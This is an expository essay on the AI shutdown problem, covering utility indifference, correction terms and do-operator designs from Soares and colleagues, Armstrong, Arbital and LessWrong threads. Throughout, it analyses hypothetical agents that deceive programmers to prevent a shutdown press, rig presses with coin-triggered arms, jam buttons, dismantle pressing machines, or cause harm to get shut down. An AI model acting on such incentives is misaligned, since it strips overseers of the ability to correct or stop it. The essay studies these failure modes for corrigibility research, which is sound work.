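# Agents that treat the human decision to shut them down as a causal intervention

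## The shutdown button, and the difference between observing a press and imposing one

The shutdown problem is how to design a useful artificial agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button and has no motive to cause or prevent the press. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, formalized it in a small model that much later work starts from. They call an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. Switching the system off is about the crudest correction, so a single button is a convenient test case.

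One family of proposed solutions uses causal interventions. Humans decide whether to press the button partly by watching the agent, so an agent that cares about the result has a reason to influence them. Under these proposals, the agent ignores this influence when it plans. It evaluates each plan as if an outside force set the button to pressed or unpressed, regardless of what the humans had decided. This removes the agent's reason to influence the humans as a way of controlling the button, but it also makes the agent plan as if a press carried no information about them.

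### Why an agent would guard its off switch

An agent that maximizes expected utility gives every outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted average. Survival need not appear anywhere in the utility function. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article from an online encyclopedia with a large section on AI alignment, has the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips. The agent expects fewer paperclips if somebody switches it off, so an action that makes a switch-off less likely earns a higher score. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". (Readers who dislike talk of machines "wanting" things can follow Thornley and read "acts as if it wants" throughout.)

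Adding a shutdown routine to such an agent doesn't help much. If the agent can edit its own code and understands that the routine will leave it with fewer paperclips, it has the same reason to delete the routine as to guard the switch. The designers therefore need an agent whose own goals favour shutting down at the right moment.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the motive to stay switched on is less general than this suggests, because an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences. Staying switched on may serve one goal and damage another, so we can't infer what the agent will do until somebody specifies the goals and their weights. That is right, but the button exists for the case in which the designers got the goals wrong, and then they can't count on the weights making the agent accept shutdown.

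Current models mostly stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and tested seven of these models on them. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the setting, with a high of 11.7% for one model on one benchmark. These systems are not strictly expected-utility maximizers, so the figures are only loosely relevant to the argument.

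### Two goals and one button

The model that Soares and colleagues use has three steps. First the agent takes an action. Then the programmers either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally the agent takes a second action. For each possible first action, the agent assigns a probability that a press will follow. It works backwards, figuring out what it would do at the last step in either case, then picks the first action with the highest expected utility given those later choices.

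Two utility functions go into the model. The normal utility, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they don't fully trust it. The shutdown utility, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. Soares and colleagues assume that somebody can supply U_S, and they admit that this is unrealistic. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of the heavy machinery at once, and if it stays active to dismantle its work, it hasn't shut down. Even with that difficulty out of the way, the programmers still have to combine the two functions into one. Soares and colleagues ask five things of the combination:

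1. If the button goes down, the agent has reason to shut down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. The agent has no incentive to press the button itself, or to get somebody else to press it.
4. When the agent builds other agents, or a successor, it has reason to make sure that they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Apart from all this, the agent maximizes U_N.

In 2015 they knew of no solution that met all five requirements. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to convert any goal into one that accepts correction. It reports that the method meets the first three requirements and the fifth, and offers an extension for the fourth.

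The obvious way to combine the functions is to score outcomes by U_N if the button stays up and by U_S if it goes down. This does meet the first demand. An agent that sees a press has only U_S left to care about, so it shuts down. The trouble comes earlier, at the first action, when both cases are still open and the agent can compare them. Write v for the normal utility it expects if the button stays up, and c for the utility it gets from shutting down after a press. Then each first action is worth:

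*(probability of no press) × v + (probability of a press) × c*

The programmers choose c. Any value works for describing what the agent should do after a press, as long as shutting down scores higher than carrying on. But the exact value matters a great deal when that description becomes one half of a combined function.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the agent has three options, named after Thornley's: Leave the button alone, Prevent the press or Cause it. If the agent leaves the button alone, the humans press it with probability 0.4, and normal operation is worth 10. Preventing the press, perhaps by deceiving the programmers, lowers the probability to 0.1 but uses up resources, so normal operation is worth only 9. Causing the press uses up the same resources and raises the probability to 0.9.

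| Value of shutdown (c) | Leave | Prevent | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.0 | **8.6** | 5.4 |
| 9 | **9.6** | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 9.3 | **11.7** |

In this example, the agent gives up utility to keep its button from being pressed when shutdown is worth 5, and to get it pressed when shutdown is worth 12. The first incentive disappears once c, the value of shutdown, passes 7, and the second appears above 10.2. Soares and colleagues prove two general theorems about actions that sacrifice utility to change the probability of a press. The agent will take any such action that makes a press less likely if c is low enough, and any that makes a press more likely if c is high enough.

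Rewarding an agent too much for being shut down can cause worse problems than an agent that turns itself off too often. If the agent can't reach its own button, it has to get humans to press it, and the reliable way to do that is to behave alarmingly. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent could deliberately cause harm to get the button pressed. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), which explores giving an AI the goal of being shut down, describes a related risk that the AI may make major changes in the world so that nothing can interfere with its shutdown plan.

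The gap between 7 and 10.2 is an unreliable target for the programmers because it exists only because the agent loses utility through manipulation in this example. If that loss falls from 1 to 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.7 and 10.02. If it falls to zero, the only safe value is 10, which is exactly what the agent expects from normal operation. That value also changes with the agent's circumstances. In an example from Soares and colleagues, an agent that starts out indifferent to a press wins the lottery, which gives it more to lose from a press and so a reason to prevent one.

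The post *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* explains why no fixed number will work. It compares two outcomes in which the button stays up, one better than the other, with a third in which the button goes down. A useful agent should spend resources to get from the worse of the first two to the better, but nothing to move between either of them and the third. If it spends nothing because it is indifferent, the third outcome must have the same utility as both of the others, which is impossible because their utilities differ.

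Thornley proves a similar result for agents that are not perfect maximizers of expected utility, as long as their preferences satisfy a handful of weaker conditions, such as planning ahead by working backwards and not caring in itself whether they have tampered with the button. Such an agent will try to prevent or cause a press, depending on which outcome it prefers. He also proves that the more patient the agent is, the more it will give up now to influence a later press. Thorstad objects to the condition about tampering because an agent that respects human preferences would mind having dodged an order. The theorem would not apply to an agent that minded enough, but such an agent would still have to be built.

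The first serious response was utility indifference, a family of methods that adjust the agent's utility as its prospects change, so that the pressed and unpressed cases stay balanced. The version in the 2015 paper compares plans by conditioning on the button's state. Its failure led Soares and colleagues to suggest briefly that "counterfactual (rather than conditional) reasoning" might help, and the causal designs take up that suggestion.

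### Seeing the button up and holding it up

Conditioning on an event means updating all one's beliefs on learning that it happened, including beliefs about what caused it. Intervening on a variable means setting its value from outside, which leaves beliefs about its usual causes unchanged. Interventions are written do(...) and are usually defined precisely with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects.

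Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, explains the difference between observing an event and imposing one with a garden sprinkler. The season affects both whether the sprinkler is on and whether it rains, and either one wets the pavement. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably hasn't rained, but someone who turns it on can't infer either from the fact that it's running. Pearl represents turning the sprinkler on by deleting the arrow from the season to the sprinkler and fixing the sprinkler at "on". This changes the sprinkler's effects but leaves the probabilities of its causes as they were.

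The shutdown button fits into a graph that is simpler still:

*agent's conduct → humans' wish to stop it → hand on the button → press → what follows*

*Human Control* (2023) uses a very similar chain but adds a decision by the agent about whether to obey. Because the graph represents the AI's planning problem, only the AI makes decisions in it, and the human is an ordinary variable. To the agent, the human's decision-making is another mechanism that its actions can affect.

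Suppose that, given how the agent has behaved, the humans try to press the button with probability 0.4, and that the button is perfectly reliable, so it goes down if and only if they try. The agent should then give nonzero probability to only two of the four combinations of human attempt (try or not) and button state (down or up). The table shows how these probabilities change when the agent learns the button's state, and when an intervention sets it.

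| | Before any news | Learns "unpressed" | do(unpressed) | Learns "pressed" | do(pressed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans try, button down | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Humans try, button up | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans don't try, button up | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Humans don't try, button down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Learning that the button is unpressed rules out the first row and leaves the third, so the probability that the humans tried drops from 0.4 to 0. Intervening with do(unpressed) leaves that probability at 0.4. Before the intervention, the probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor for each link in the chain: the probability of the wish given the conduct, of the hand given the wish, of the press given the hand, and so on. To apply do(unpressed), the agent removes the factor for the press, sets the press to "unpressed", and multiplies the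 remaining factors as before. The agent therefore assigns probability 0.4 to a hand pushing a button that doesn't go down, which never happens with a reliable button.

To evaluate do(unpressed), the agent calculates with an altered model in which nothing connects the hand to the button. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) and Vassend's *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (2022) both caution that do(...) doesn't stand for an event in the original set of possibilities. So the agent can't come to believe do(unpressed) by looking at the world, in the way it could discover that a stranger had jammed the button.

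The alteration is attractive because, in the altered model, the agent cannot affect whether the button is pressed, even by charming or frightening the humans. But the humans' wish to stop the agent may have effects other than a press, such as a change of plans or an angry phone call, and do(unpressed) leaves the probability of those effects unchanged.

The discarded information can be valuable. Thorstad argues that a human's request to stop is a credible signal that continuing could end in catastrophe. An agent that updates on the request may then prefer to comply, much as Thorstad's dog drops what it has found on a walk when told to, even though it would rather eat it. If all agents responded this way, conditioning on the request would help solve the problem of getting them to accept shutdown.

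How far this goes depends on what the agent cares about. Soares and colleagues imagine programmers who tell an agent to maximize the inner satisfaction of all humans, and who count on being able to complain if it does something alarming. The agent starts investigating whether opiates or stimulants work better. Even if it understands that the programmers want to turn it off, it resists, because a world without the drugs scores lower on the goal they gave it. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes a similar criticism of the off-switch game, a 2017 model in which an agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure of a human's utility function. The result holds only for an agent that is already trying to maximize the human's utility.

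### Whose act gets the intervention

Philosophers have argued for decades about how the difference between seeing and doing should affect rational choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should treat acts as evidence and choose the one with the highest expected utility, weighting each outcome by its ordinary conditional probability given that one performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. In the version built on causal graphs, each outcome is weighted by its probability under do(act).

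The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between observing an act and imposing one with a woman named Cheryl, who sometimes has a potassium deficiency without knowing it. The deficiency makes her more likely to eat bananas and more likely to get a migraine, but the bananas themselves are harmless. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 given that she eats a banana and about 0.12 given that she doesn't, so under the simplest form of EDT she should not eat it. Under do(eat) and do(don't eat), the probability is 0.26 either way, so under CDT she should eat the banana because she enjoys it and it doesn't affect her risk.

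CDT thus has Cheryl cut the arrows into her own act. The shutdown designs have the agent cut the arrows into a press, which is someone else's act, so the usual justification doesn't carry over. When Cheryl deliberates, her choice arguably replaces whatever normally makes her reach for a banana, so calling it an intervention may be accurate. The encyclopedia notes that if she knows she is intervening, her own model of the situation no longer includes the arrow from the deficiency, and EDT and CDT then recommend the same act.

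The agent can know that the humans will decide whether to shut it down, that their reasons will be connected with its own conduct, and that their decision will determine whether the button is pressed. Yet it plans with a model in which none of this affects the button. This appeals to the designers because it removes the agent's motive to manipulate the humans. But the agent still assigns a 0.4 probability to the humans trying to press the button and failing, and it will plan for that. *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, an Alignment Forum post about one such design, attributes the design's failures to the agent's "weird beliefs" about how the button relates to what the humans intend.

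## The agent that assumes its button will stay unpressed

Utility indifference goes back to a 2010 report of the same name by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong imagines a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat doesn't stop the AI from misbehaving, but gives it the extra task of getting control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. If the AI valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, however, a plan that ignored the explosives would be simpler, and the AI would most likely defect without disarming them.

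The designers can't write down the right value for destruction without knowing how much utility the AI expects from defecting. If they knew that, they would set that utility to zero or minus infinity instead. Armstrong wanted a method that works on a utility function too complicated for humans to understand.

Another idea was to give the AI a false belief that nobody would ever push the button. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, objects that "nobody will push the button" is hard to define in basic terms, and that false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Armstrong therefore changed the AI's values instead of its beliefs. The resulting AI behaves much like one with the false belief.

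In Armstrong's setup, the button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event, ideally a quantum measurement, has a tiny chance of blocking it. Among the possible worlds that share the same history up to that event, the AI's utility might average 50 where the signal is blocked and 2 where it gets through. Armstrong would then add 48 to the utility of every world where it gets through. This makes the averages equal, and he proves that the AI's decisions before the event then don't depend on how likely the signal is to get through. The designers can therefore make that probability as close to 1 as they like, but it shouldn't be exactly 1, because the average over the blocked worlds would be zero divided by zero.

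The post *Proper value learning through indifference* extends the method from shutdown to any change of goals. It explains the size of the payment with the example of a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks money does a tenth as much good at Oxfam. Someone who wants the £10 to go to Oxfam can make the donor indifferent by giving £9 to the malaria charity, because the donor values £10 given to Oxfam as much as £1 given to the malaria charity.

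An AI can receive compensation directly in utility, but the donor's calculation has to change. Suppose the new utility function is the old one minus 10 on every outcome. The AI would behave exactly as before, so by the donor's calculation it has lost nothing and needs no compensation. Yet its score would drop by 10, so it would resist the new function. In the post, the compensation is therefore the utility the AI would have expected under the old function minus the utility it expects under the new one, as measured by the new one.

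### The correction term

Soares and colleagues, whose paper Armstrong co-wrote, put this payment into their three-step model. The agent still gets U_N if the button stays up, but if the button goes down it gets U_S plus a correction f(a1) that depends on its first action, a1:

*f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1]*

E is an expected value. The condition after the bar is what the agent treats as learned, and a1, after the semicolon, is the action whose results it is working out. The first term is a bonus that makes up for the normal utility the agent loses if the button is pressed, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second is a penalty that cancels what the agent expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to cause one.

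The agent can calculate f without circularity, even though the expected values that define f depend on what the agent will do at the last step, which depends on its utility function, which contains f. By the last step the first action is over, so f is a constant, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change which is best. After a press, the agent therefore does whatever is best under U_S. It can work out that action first and then calculate f.

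Before it has seen the button, the agent values a first action by averaging over the two cases:

*P(not pressed; a1) × E[U_N | not pressed; a1] + P(pressed; a1) × (E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1))*

Now replace f(a1) with its definition. The two U_S terms in the bracket cancel, which leaves E[U_N | not pressed; a1]. That is also the value of the unpressed case. Since the two probabilities add up to 1, the whole expression reduces to:

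*E[U_N | not pressed; a1]*

The expression no longer contains U_S or the probability of a press. A U_N-maximizer that was certain no press was coming would calculate the same quantity, so the two agents choose the same first action.

In the earlier example with made-up numbers, normal operation was worth 10 if the agent left the button alone, and 9 if it spent resources on preventing or causing a press. With the correction, those are the final scores for the three options, whatever the value of shutdown. If shutdown is worth 5, f comes to 5 for leaving the button alone and 4 for the other two. If shutdown is worth 12, f comes to −2 and −3. The agent leaves the button alone each time, and it no longer matters if it wins the lottery, because the bonus grows along with its prospects. (In a task with many steps, f needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history.)

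Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent won't give up any U_N, however little, just to change the probability of a press. This doesn't rule out all manipulation, because the theorem measures U_N given that the button stays up, and an agent can increase that value by arranging *when* the button goes down.

### The coin and the arm

Suppose the agent is about to see a coin toss. U_N is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch, or build a tiny mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Leaving aside any presses by humans, the probabilities are:

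| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, button up | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, button up | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tails, button down | 0 | 0.5 |
| Heads, given that the button is up | 0.5 | 1 |
| Value to the agent | 5 | **10** |

If the agent watches, an unpressed button is no evidence about how the coin landed, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Because the agent assumes the button will stay unpressed, it treats heads as certain, calculates an expected utility of 10, and builds the arm.

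The coin is still fair, so half the time it lands tails, the arm comes down and the agent shuts itself off. The agent loses nothing when this happens, because the correction credits it with the 10 it would have expected with the button up. It would build the arm even if doing so reduced U_N by 4, because building would still score 6 and watching would score 5.

The agent can use any gamble in place of the coin, however long the odds. Soares and colleagues expect such an agent to take wild risks and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes. If it can't reach its own button, it could commit to doing something destructive whenever it gets bad news, so that humans press the button.

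The agent can also have the reverse motive. Suppose somebody has already built an arm that presses the button on *heads*. The button then stays up only on tails, which is worth 0, and the agent can get back to 5 by removing the arm. If humans tend to shut the agent down after an event that U_N scores very highly, the agent has the same reason to remove that tendency, and Soares and colleagues point out that it would have an incentive to modify the programmers. This is arguably the more dangerous of the two motives, because an extremely high score is a likely sign of a mistake in U_N, which is when the humans need the button.

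This trick fails against Armstrong's version with the wire. If the arm presses the button on tails and the wire blocks the signal, the coin has still landed tails, so the arm is worth no more to the agent than watching the coin. This holds only while the agent can't influence the random event. An agent that could make the wire fail when it won a lottery could use the trick again.

The wire version has a different fault: its agent takes bad bets. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, explain why with another coin. An agent that gets a fixed reward whenever the coin lands heads, whatever else happens, will bet on tails at any odds, because losing the bet doesn't reduce its reward. An agent certain of tails would do the same. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the two agents always behave alike if the event is "unriggable", meaning that nothing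 the agent does can change its probability. A quantum event on a wire can meet that condition. So the agent with the wire plans as if the signal will never get through, and it would stake everything it owns on the wire failing (a later proof uses a similar bet, of one paperclip against a million).

A press by humans who are watching the agent is not unriggable, so the proof doesn't cover it.

### Machinery that nobody can stop

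The correction also makes the agent careless about whether shutdown will work. Soares and colleagues imagine it starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. It could make the machines stop safely when the button is pressed, but that takes a little extra time.

Suppose software without a safe halt is worth 10 in normal operation, and software with one is worth 9.99. After a press, machines without the halt cause a disaster that U_S scores at −1,000, while machines with it score 0. The correction is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010 without the halt and 9.99 − 0 = 9.99 with it. Adding the correction to the U_S score gives the agent a total after a press of 10 without the halt and 9.99 with it. The agent therefore leaves out the halt to gain 0.01, and it would do so however bad the disaster was, because the correction grows to match. The same reasoning applies when the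 agent builds successors or changes its own code.

Arbital traces the problem to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility and offers a rule of thumb: "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Its article credits the argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein, who co-wrote the 2015 paper. If the agent expects its later selves to recalculate the correction but doesn't build that recalculation into its present goals, it will disapprove of what they do. If it does build it in, any damage to its performance after a press brings a matching bonus, so it has no reason to keep its shutdown function.

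It is unclear whether Armstrong's original version escapes this problem. Soares and colleagues write that it does, but Armstrong's own 2015 paper lists the problem among those still open. Armstrong also warns there that an indifferent AI may dismantle the button if it needs the raw materials. He writes that indifference requires the agent to be ready to sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now, but acknowledges that this may be undesirable.

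Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that agents due to change goals should have slightly less than the full reward expected after the change subtracted. If the full amount were subtracted, an agent would expect to lose nothing by deleting its correction. Subtracting slightly less leaves the agent with a slight interest in doing well under the new goal. But applying this adjustment to the button would also give the agent a slight interest in whether the button is pressed, which the correction was meant to remove.

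### Fixing the probability of a press

Another approach drops the correction and fixes the weights of the two cases. In Arbital's version, the agent scores an action a by:

*0.75 × E[U_N | a, not pressed] + 0.25 × E[U_S | a, pressed]*

The agent uses these weights regardless of the real probability of a press, so it should have no incentive to change that probability. Unlike the corrected agent, it still cares about U_S. In the construction example, it would write the safe halt, giving up 0.75 × 0.01 to avoid losing 0.25 × 1,000.

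But the expected values are still conditional on the button's state, so the coin trick works here too. Arbital's example is an asteroid that has a 99% chance of hitting Earth. Suppose U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and U_S is 10 either way. If the button press is independent of the asteroid, the agent's score is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.25. If the agent instead seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits, an unpressed button means the asteroid has missed, and the score rises to 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 10 = 77.5. The agent acts as if its commitment had cut the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%. In the same way, it could buy a lottery ticket, commit to pressing the button if the ticket loses, and act as if it had a 75% chance of winning. Arbital calls a button used like this an "improbability drive".

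Part of the oddity is that 0.25 needn't be close to the real probability of a press. Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered a rule that would make the two match. The agent looks for an action and a probability q such that the action is best if the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at q, and the real chance of a press given that action is also q. In the simpler form of the rule, the agent still conditions on the press.

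The asteroid shows how the search can fail. Let a strike be equally bad under U_N and U_S, and start with q at 10%:

1. Pressing if and only if the asteroid hits seems to lower the chance of a strike to 10%, so the agent adopts that plan. But the asteroid will hit with probability 99%, so q should have been 99%.
2. With q at 99%, the agent does better to press if and only if the asteroid *misses*. A strike now goes with an unpressed button, which has a weight of only 1%. But under this plan the real chance of a press is 1%.
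3. With q at 1%, the first plan looks best again, and q goes back to 99%.

No other plan can break the cycle. If q matched the real probability of a press, the agent would calculate the real chance of a strike, 99%. But for any q, one of the two plans above appears to cut that chance to 50% or less, so the agent would always switch. This result depends on U_S counting the strike as a serious loss. If U_S ignored the asteroid, pressing if and only if it hits would be a stable choice with q at 99%, and the agent would settle on using its button as an improbability drive.

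### Managing the news

Soares and colleagues compare the agent that builds the arm with one that follows evidential decision theory. They borrow a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who complained in 1981 that the theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters beyond one's control. In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, Gallow explains the charge that the theory favours acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse than the alternatives would. The arm fits this description well because it guarantees that an unpressed button is good news about the coin without affecting the coin.

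The comparison is loose, though, because an evidential agent treats its own act as evidence, whereas the agent in the 2015 model treats the button press as evidence. The model supplies a probability for each observation after each first action, and those probabilities could be purely causal. Even then, the agent would build the arm, because the correction credits it with 10 when the coin lands tails and the button is pressed. Having the agent use causal decision theory for its own choices therefore wouldn't stop it from building the arm, so the designers would have to change the conditional expectations in its utility function.

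The counterfactual reasoning that Soares and colleagues suggest as a fix would remove the arm's appeal, because holding the button up, unlike learning that it stayed up, does not make heads more likely. Olah and Taylor's full proposal applies this idea with the do-operator. Soares and colleagues thought the unstoppable machinery would be harder to fix, because indifference works largely by compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown.

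## The first repair: intervening on the press

*Corrigibility* came out in October 2014, ahead of the workshop that published it the next year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose research team included three of the paper's four authors, announced it in *New paper* (2014). Soares also announced it on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers. Commenters there discussed the paper's suggestion of counterfactual reasoning.

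A commenter named Karl suggested replacing the corrected agent's assumption that nobody will press the button with the assumption that it will go on pursuing U_N even after a press. An agent planning on that basis gains nothing from a mechanical arm that presses the button on tails, because tails is worth 0 to it whether the button is up or down. But it also has no reason to prepare for a shutdown. Another commenter therefore mixed the two goals in fixed proportions, so the agent plans as if it will shut down with probability p and carry on with probability 1 − p, whatever it observes.

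Soares agreed that the agent should plan as if the probability of a press were fixed and independent of whether the programmers press the button. He proposed doing this with a causal intervention, and said that he and his colleagues had already found something similar but hadn't written it up. He also dropped p, because giving U_S twice the weight has the same effect as doubling every value of U_S.

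### Adding the two goals together

A commenter on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a later LessWrong post, describes Soares's formula as the do-operator version of the attempt in the paper. The agent's utility is:

*if the button is unpressed: U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)]*

*if the button is pressed: U_S + E[U_N | do(unpressed)]*

In both cases, the agent gets the ordinary utility of what actually happens, plus a correction term for what would have happened with the button in the other position. To calculate this term, the agent takes its model of the world from after its first action but before any observation, intervenes to set the button to the other position, and averages over everything else. The average includes its own later behaviour, so it expects to shut down under do(pressed) and to keep pursuing U_N under do(unpressed).

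The added utility is constant by the last step, like the correction in the 2015 paper, so the agent maximizes U_S if it sees a press and U_N if it doesn't.

But the correction conditions on the button's state, whereas Soares's formula intervenes on it. The correction also subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down. Soares's formula makes the pressed and unpressed cases equal without subtracting anything, by adding the shutdown utility to the unpressed case as well, so it is consistent with Arbital's rule against putting a minus sign in front of a utility function.

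In the earlier example, normal operation was worth 10 if the agent left the button alone and 9 if it prevented or caused a press. If shutdown is worth c, leaving the button alone now scores 10 + c whether or not the button is pressed, and the other two options score 9 + c. The agent therefore leaves the button alone whatever c is, and the probability of a press does not affect the scores, as was the case with the correction.

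The agent now also has a reason to build machines that people can stop. Software without a safe halt is worth 10 in normal operation and −1,000 after a press, while software with one is worth 9.99 and 0. Soares's formula adds the two values, giving −990 without the halt and 9.99 with it, so the agent includes the halt. Soares thought the new formula met all five of the paper's demands, but he wasn't too confident, because his team had taken a while to notice the news-managing problem in their first version.

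But the agent weighs the halt against everything else it wants, and it would leave the halt out if that raised U_N by more than 1,000. The commenter who had proposed the fixed proportions thought this was dangerous, because the decisions with the most U_N at stake are also the most dangerous ones. An AI might decide it must take over the world in order to save it, build an army of subordinate agents, and conclude that making them obey shutdown commands isn't worth the risk of failure. Scaling up U_S would prevent this, but shutdown would then dominate the agent's smaller decisions. The commenter answered that a well-designed U_S would penalize large failures much more heavily than small ones. That makes the solution depend more on U_S, which Soares agreed was already really hard to specify.

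The formula also gives the agent no reason to preserve the programmers' ability to press the button. Another commenter imagined programmers who press the button with a remote-controlled machine, and an agent that takes the machine apart to make paperclips. Under do(pressed), the button is pressed even if nothing is left that could press it, so the agent loses nothing by dismantling the machine. The agent will use no resources to keep a press possible, though it will make sure that its equipment responds to one.

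Soares also worried that the formula depended on one particular agent's expectations. Another agent might maximize the same utility function, with the first agent's expectations written into it, and look for places where those expectations were wrong. For example, if the first agent expected 20 from normal operation but the true figure was 10, the second agent would get 10 + c with the button up and 20 + c with it down, so it would have a reason to get the button pressed.

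### The arm again

Under do(unpressed), the coin from the earlier example (worth 10 on heads and 0 on tails) still lands tails half the time. When it does, the arm comes down, but the button doesn't move. The expected U_N is 5 with or without the arm, so the agent has no reason to build it.

The same reasoning solves the asteroid case. Even if the agent commits to pressing the button when the asteroid hits, the chance of a strike under do(unpressed) stays at 99%. According to Arbital, this is why Olah and Taylor's proposal uses the do-operator. Once the agent severs the causes of the press, it has no reason to correlate the press with anything. In the comments on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a defender of that post's design makes the same point about using the button to make bad luck less likely. The trick needs a mechanism that would cause a press, and an agent planning with do(...) acts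 as though no such mechanism exists.

This argument works if the agent evaluates its whole plan under the interventions, by choosing the first action with the highest value of:

*E[U_N | do(unpressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)]*

Soares's formula does something slightly different. It intervenes only when it calculates the payment, and the agent then averages the resulting utilities using the real probabilities, in which the arm works. The thread contains no calculation for the coin and the arm, but the numbers are easy to supply. Let shutting down be worth a constant s, and leave aside any presses by humans:

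| | Watch | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Heads (probability 0.5) | button up: 10 + s | button up: 10 + s |
| Tails (probability 0.5) | button up: 0 + s | button down: s + 5 |
| Value under Soares's formula | 5 + s | **7.5 + s** |
| Value of the whole plan under do(...) | 5 + s | 5 + s |

With the arm in place, tails leads to a press, and the agent then receives 5, the average value of the coin before anyone has seen it. The agent therefore gets 5 instead of 0 when the coin lands tails, and it would give up as much as 2.5 of U_N to have the arm in place.

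The arm is worth less to this agent than to the one in the 2015 paper, and the difference grows as the odds of winning get longer. If a lottery ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning 1,000, and an arm presses the button when the ticket loses, the ticket alone is worth 1. The conditioning agent values the ticket and the arm together at 1,000, because it treats the win as certain. Under Soares's formula, they are worth 0.001 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 1 = 1.999. However long the odds, the arm less than doubles the value of a gamble like this, so the agent has much less reason to take wild risks. It still has a reason to get its own button pressed, which the paper's third demand rules out.

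In general, the formula gives each first action the value of the whole plan under do(...), plus a surplus:

*P(unpressed) × (E[U_N | unpressed] − E[U_N | do(unpressed)])*
*+ P(pressed) × (E[U_S | pressed] − E[U_S | do(pressed)])*

For the arm, the surplus is 0.5 × (10 − 5) + 0.5 × (s − s) = 2.5. It is zero if the press carries no information about either utility, as in the example with the three options, but humans press shutdown buttons for reasons, so a real press almost always carries some information. The agent benefits if humans tend to press when U_N is low, but if they tend to press when U_N is suspiciously high, the surplus is negative and the agent has a reason to stop them.

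The U_S line gives the agent a separate motive to interfere with the button. Suppose a crane has a load in the air half the time, and shutting down is worth −1,000 while the load is up and 0 otherwise. The humans press the button with probability 0.4, at a time unrelated to the load's position. If the agent jams the button whenever the load is up, a press can only come at a convenient time. The surplus is 0.2 × (0 − (−500)) = 100, so the agent will jam the button even if doing so lowers U_N somewhat. There can be good reasons to jam a button, but an emergency may well begin while the load is up, when the button would not work.

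Evaluating the whole plan under do(...) removes all of these motives, and so does calculating the compensation term at the moment of the press from everything relevant that has happened so far. Soares's rough sketch for longer tasks partly does the latter by using a separate compensation term for every partial history of actions and observations. That would stop the trick from working with a coin the agent had already seen, but the agent could get around this by not looking at the coin until the arm had acted.

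### Selling the agent a promise that never comes due

Another commenter in the thread found a fault that remains even when the agent evaluates the whole plan under do(...), and called it "Benja's blackmail", after Benja Fallenstein. The agent is certain that its button will be pressed and cannot prevent it. Somebody offers it a deal in which it gives up 1 unit of U_N now and receives 2 if the button counts as unpressed. Without the deal, U_N is 0.

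The deal is a pure bet, since it changes the agent's payoffs but not the probability of the press. The agent accepts it even though it will certainly pay 1 and get nothing back. Its utility after a press is U_S + E[U_N | do(unpressed)], and the deal doesn't affect U_S. The agent calculates the other term as if the button were kept unpressed. In that case it would pay 1 and receive 2, for a net gain of 1, whereas refusing would give it 0.

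In the paper's model, the agent makes a single observation, which counts as a press if it belongs to a certain set. The commenter pointed out that the agent would refuse if the 2 units depended on the observation itself. The intervention leaves the observation as it is and changes only whether it belongs to the set, so the agent would still expect to lose its 1 unit. But it is hard to say what changing the set would mean. One commenter asked whether it means that whoever wrote the list of presses made a different decision that day.

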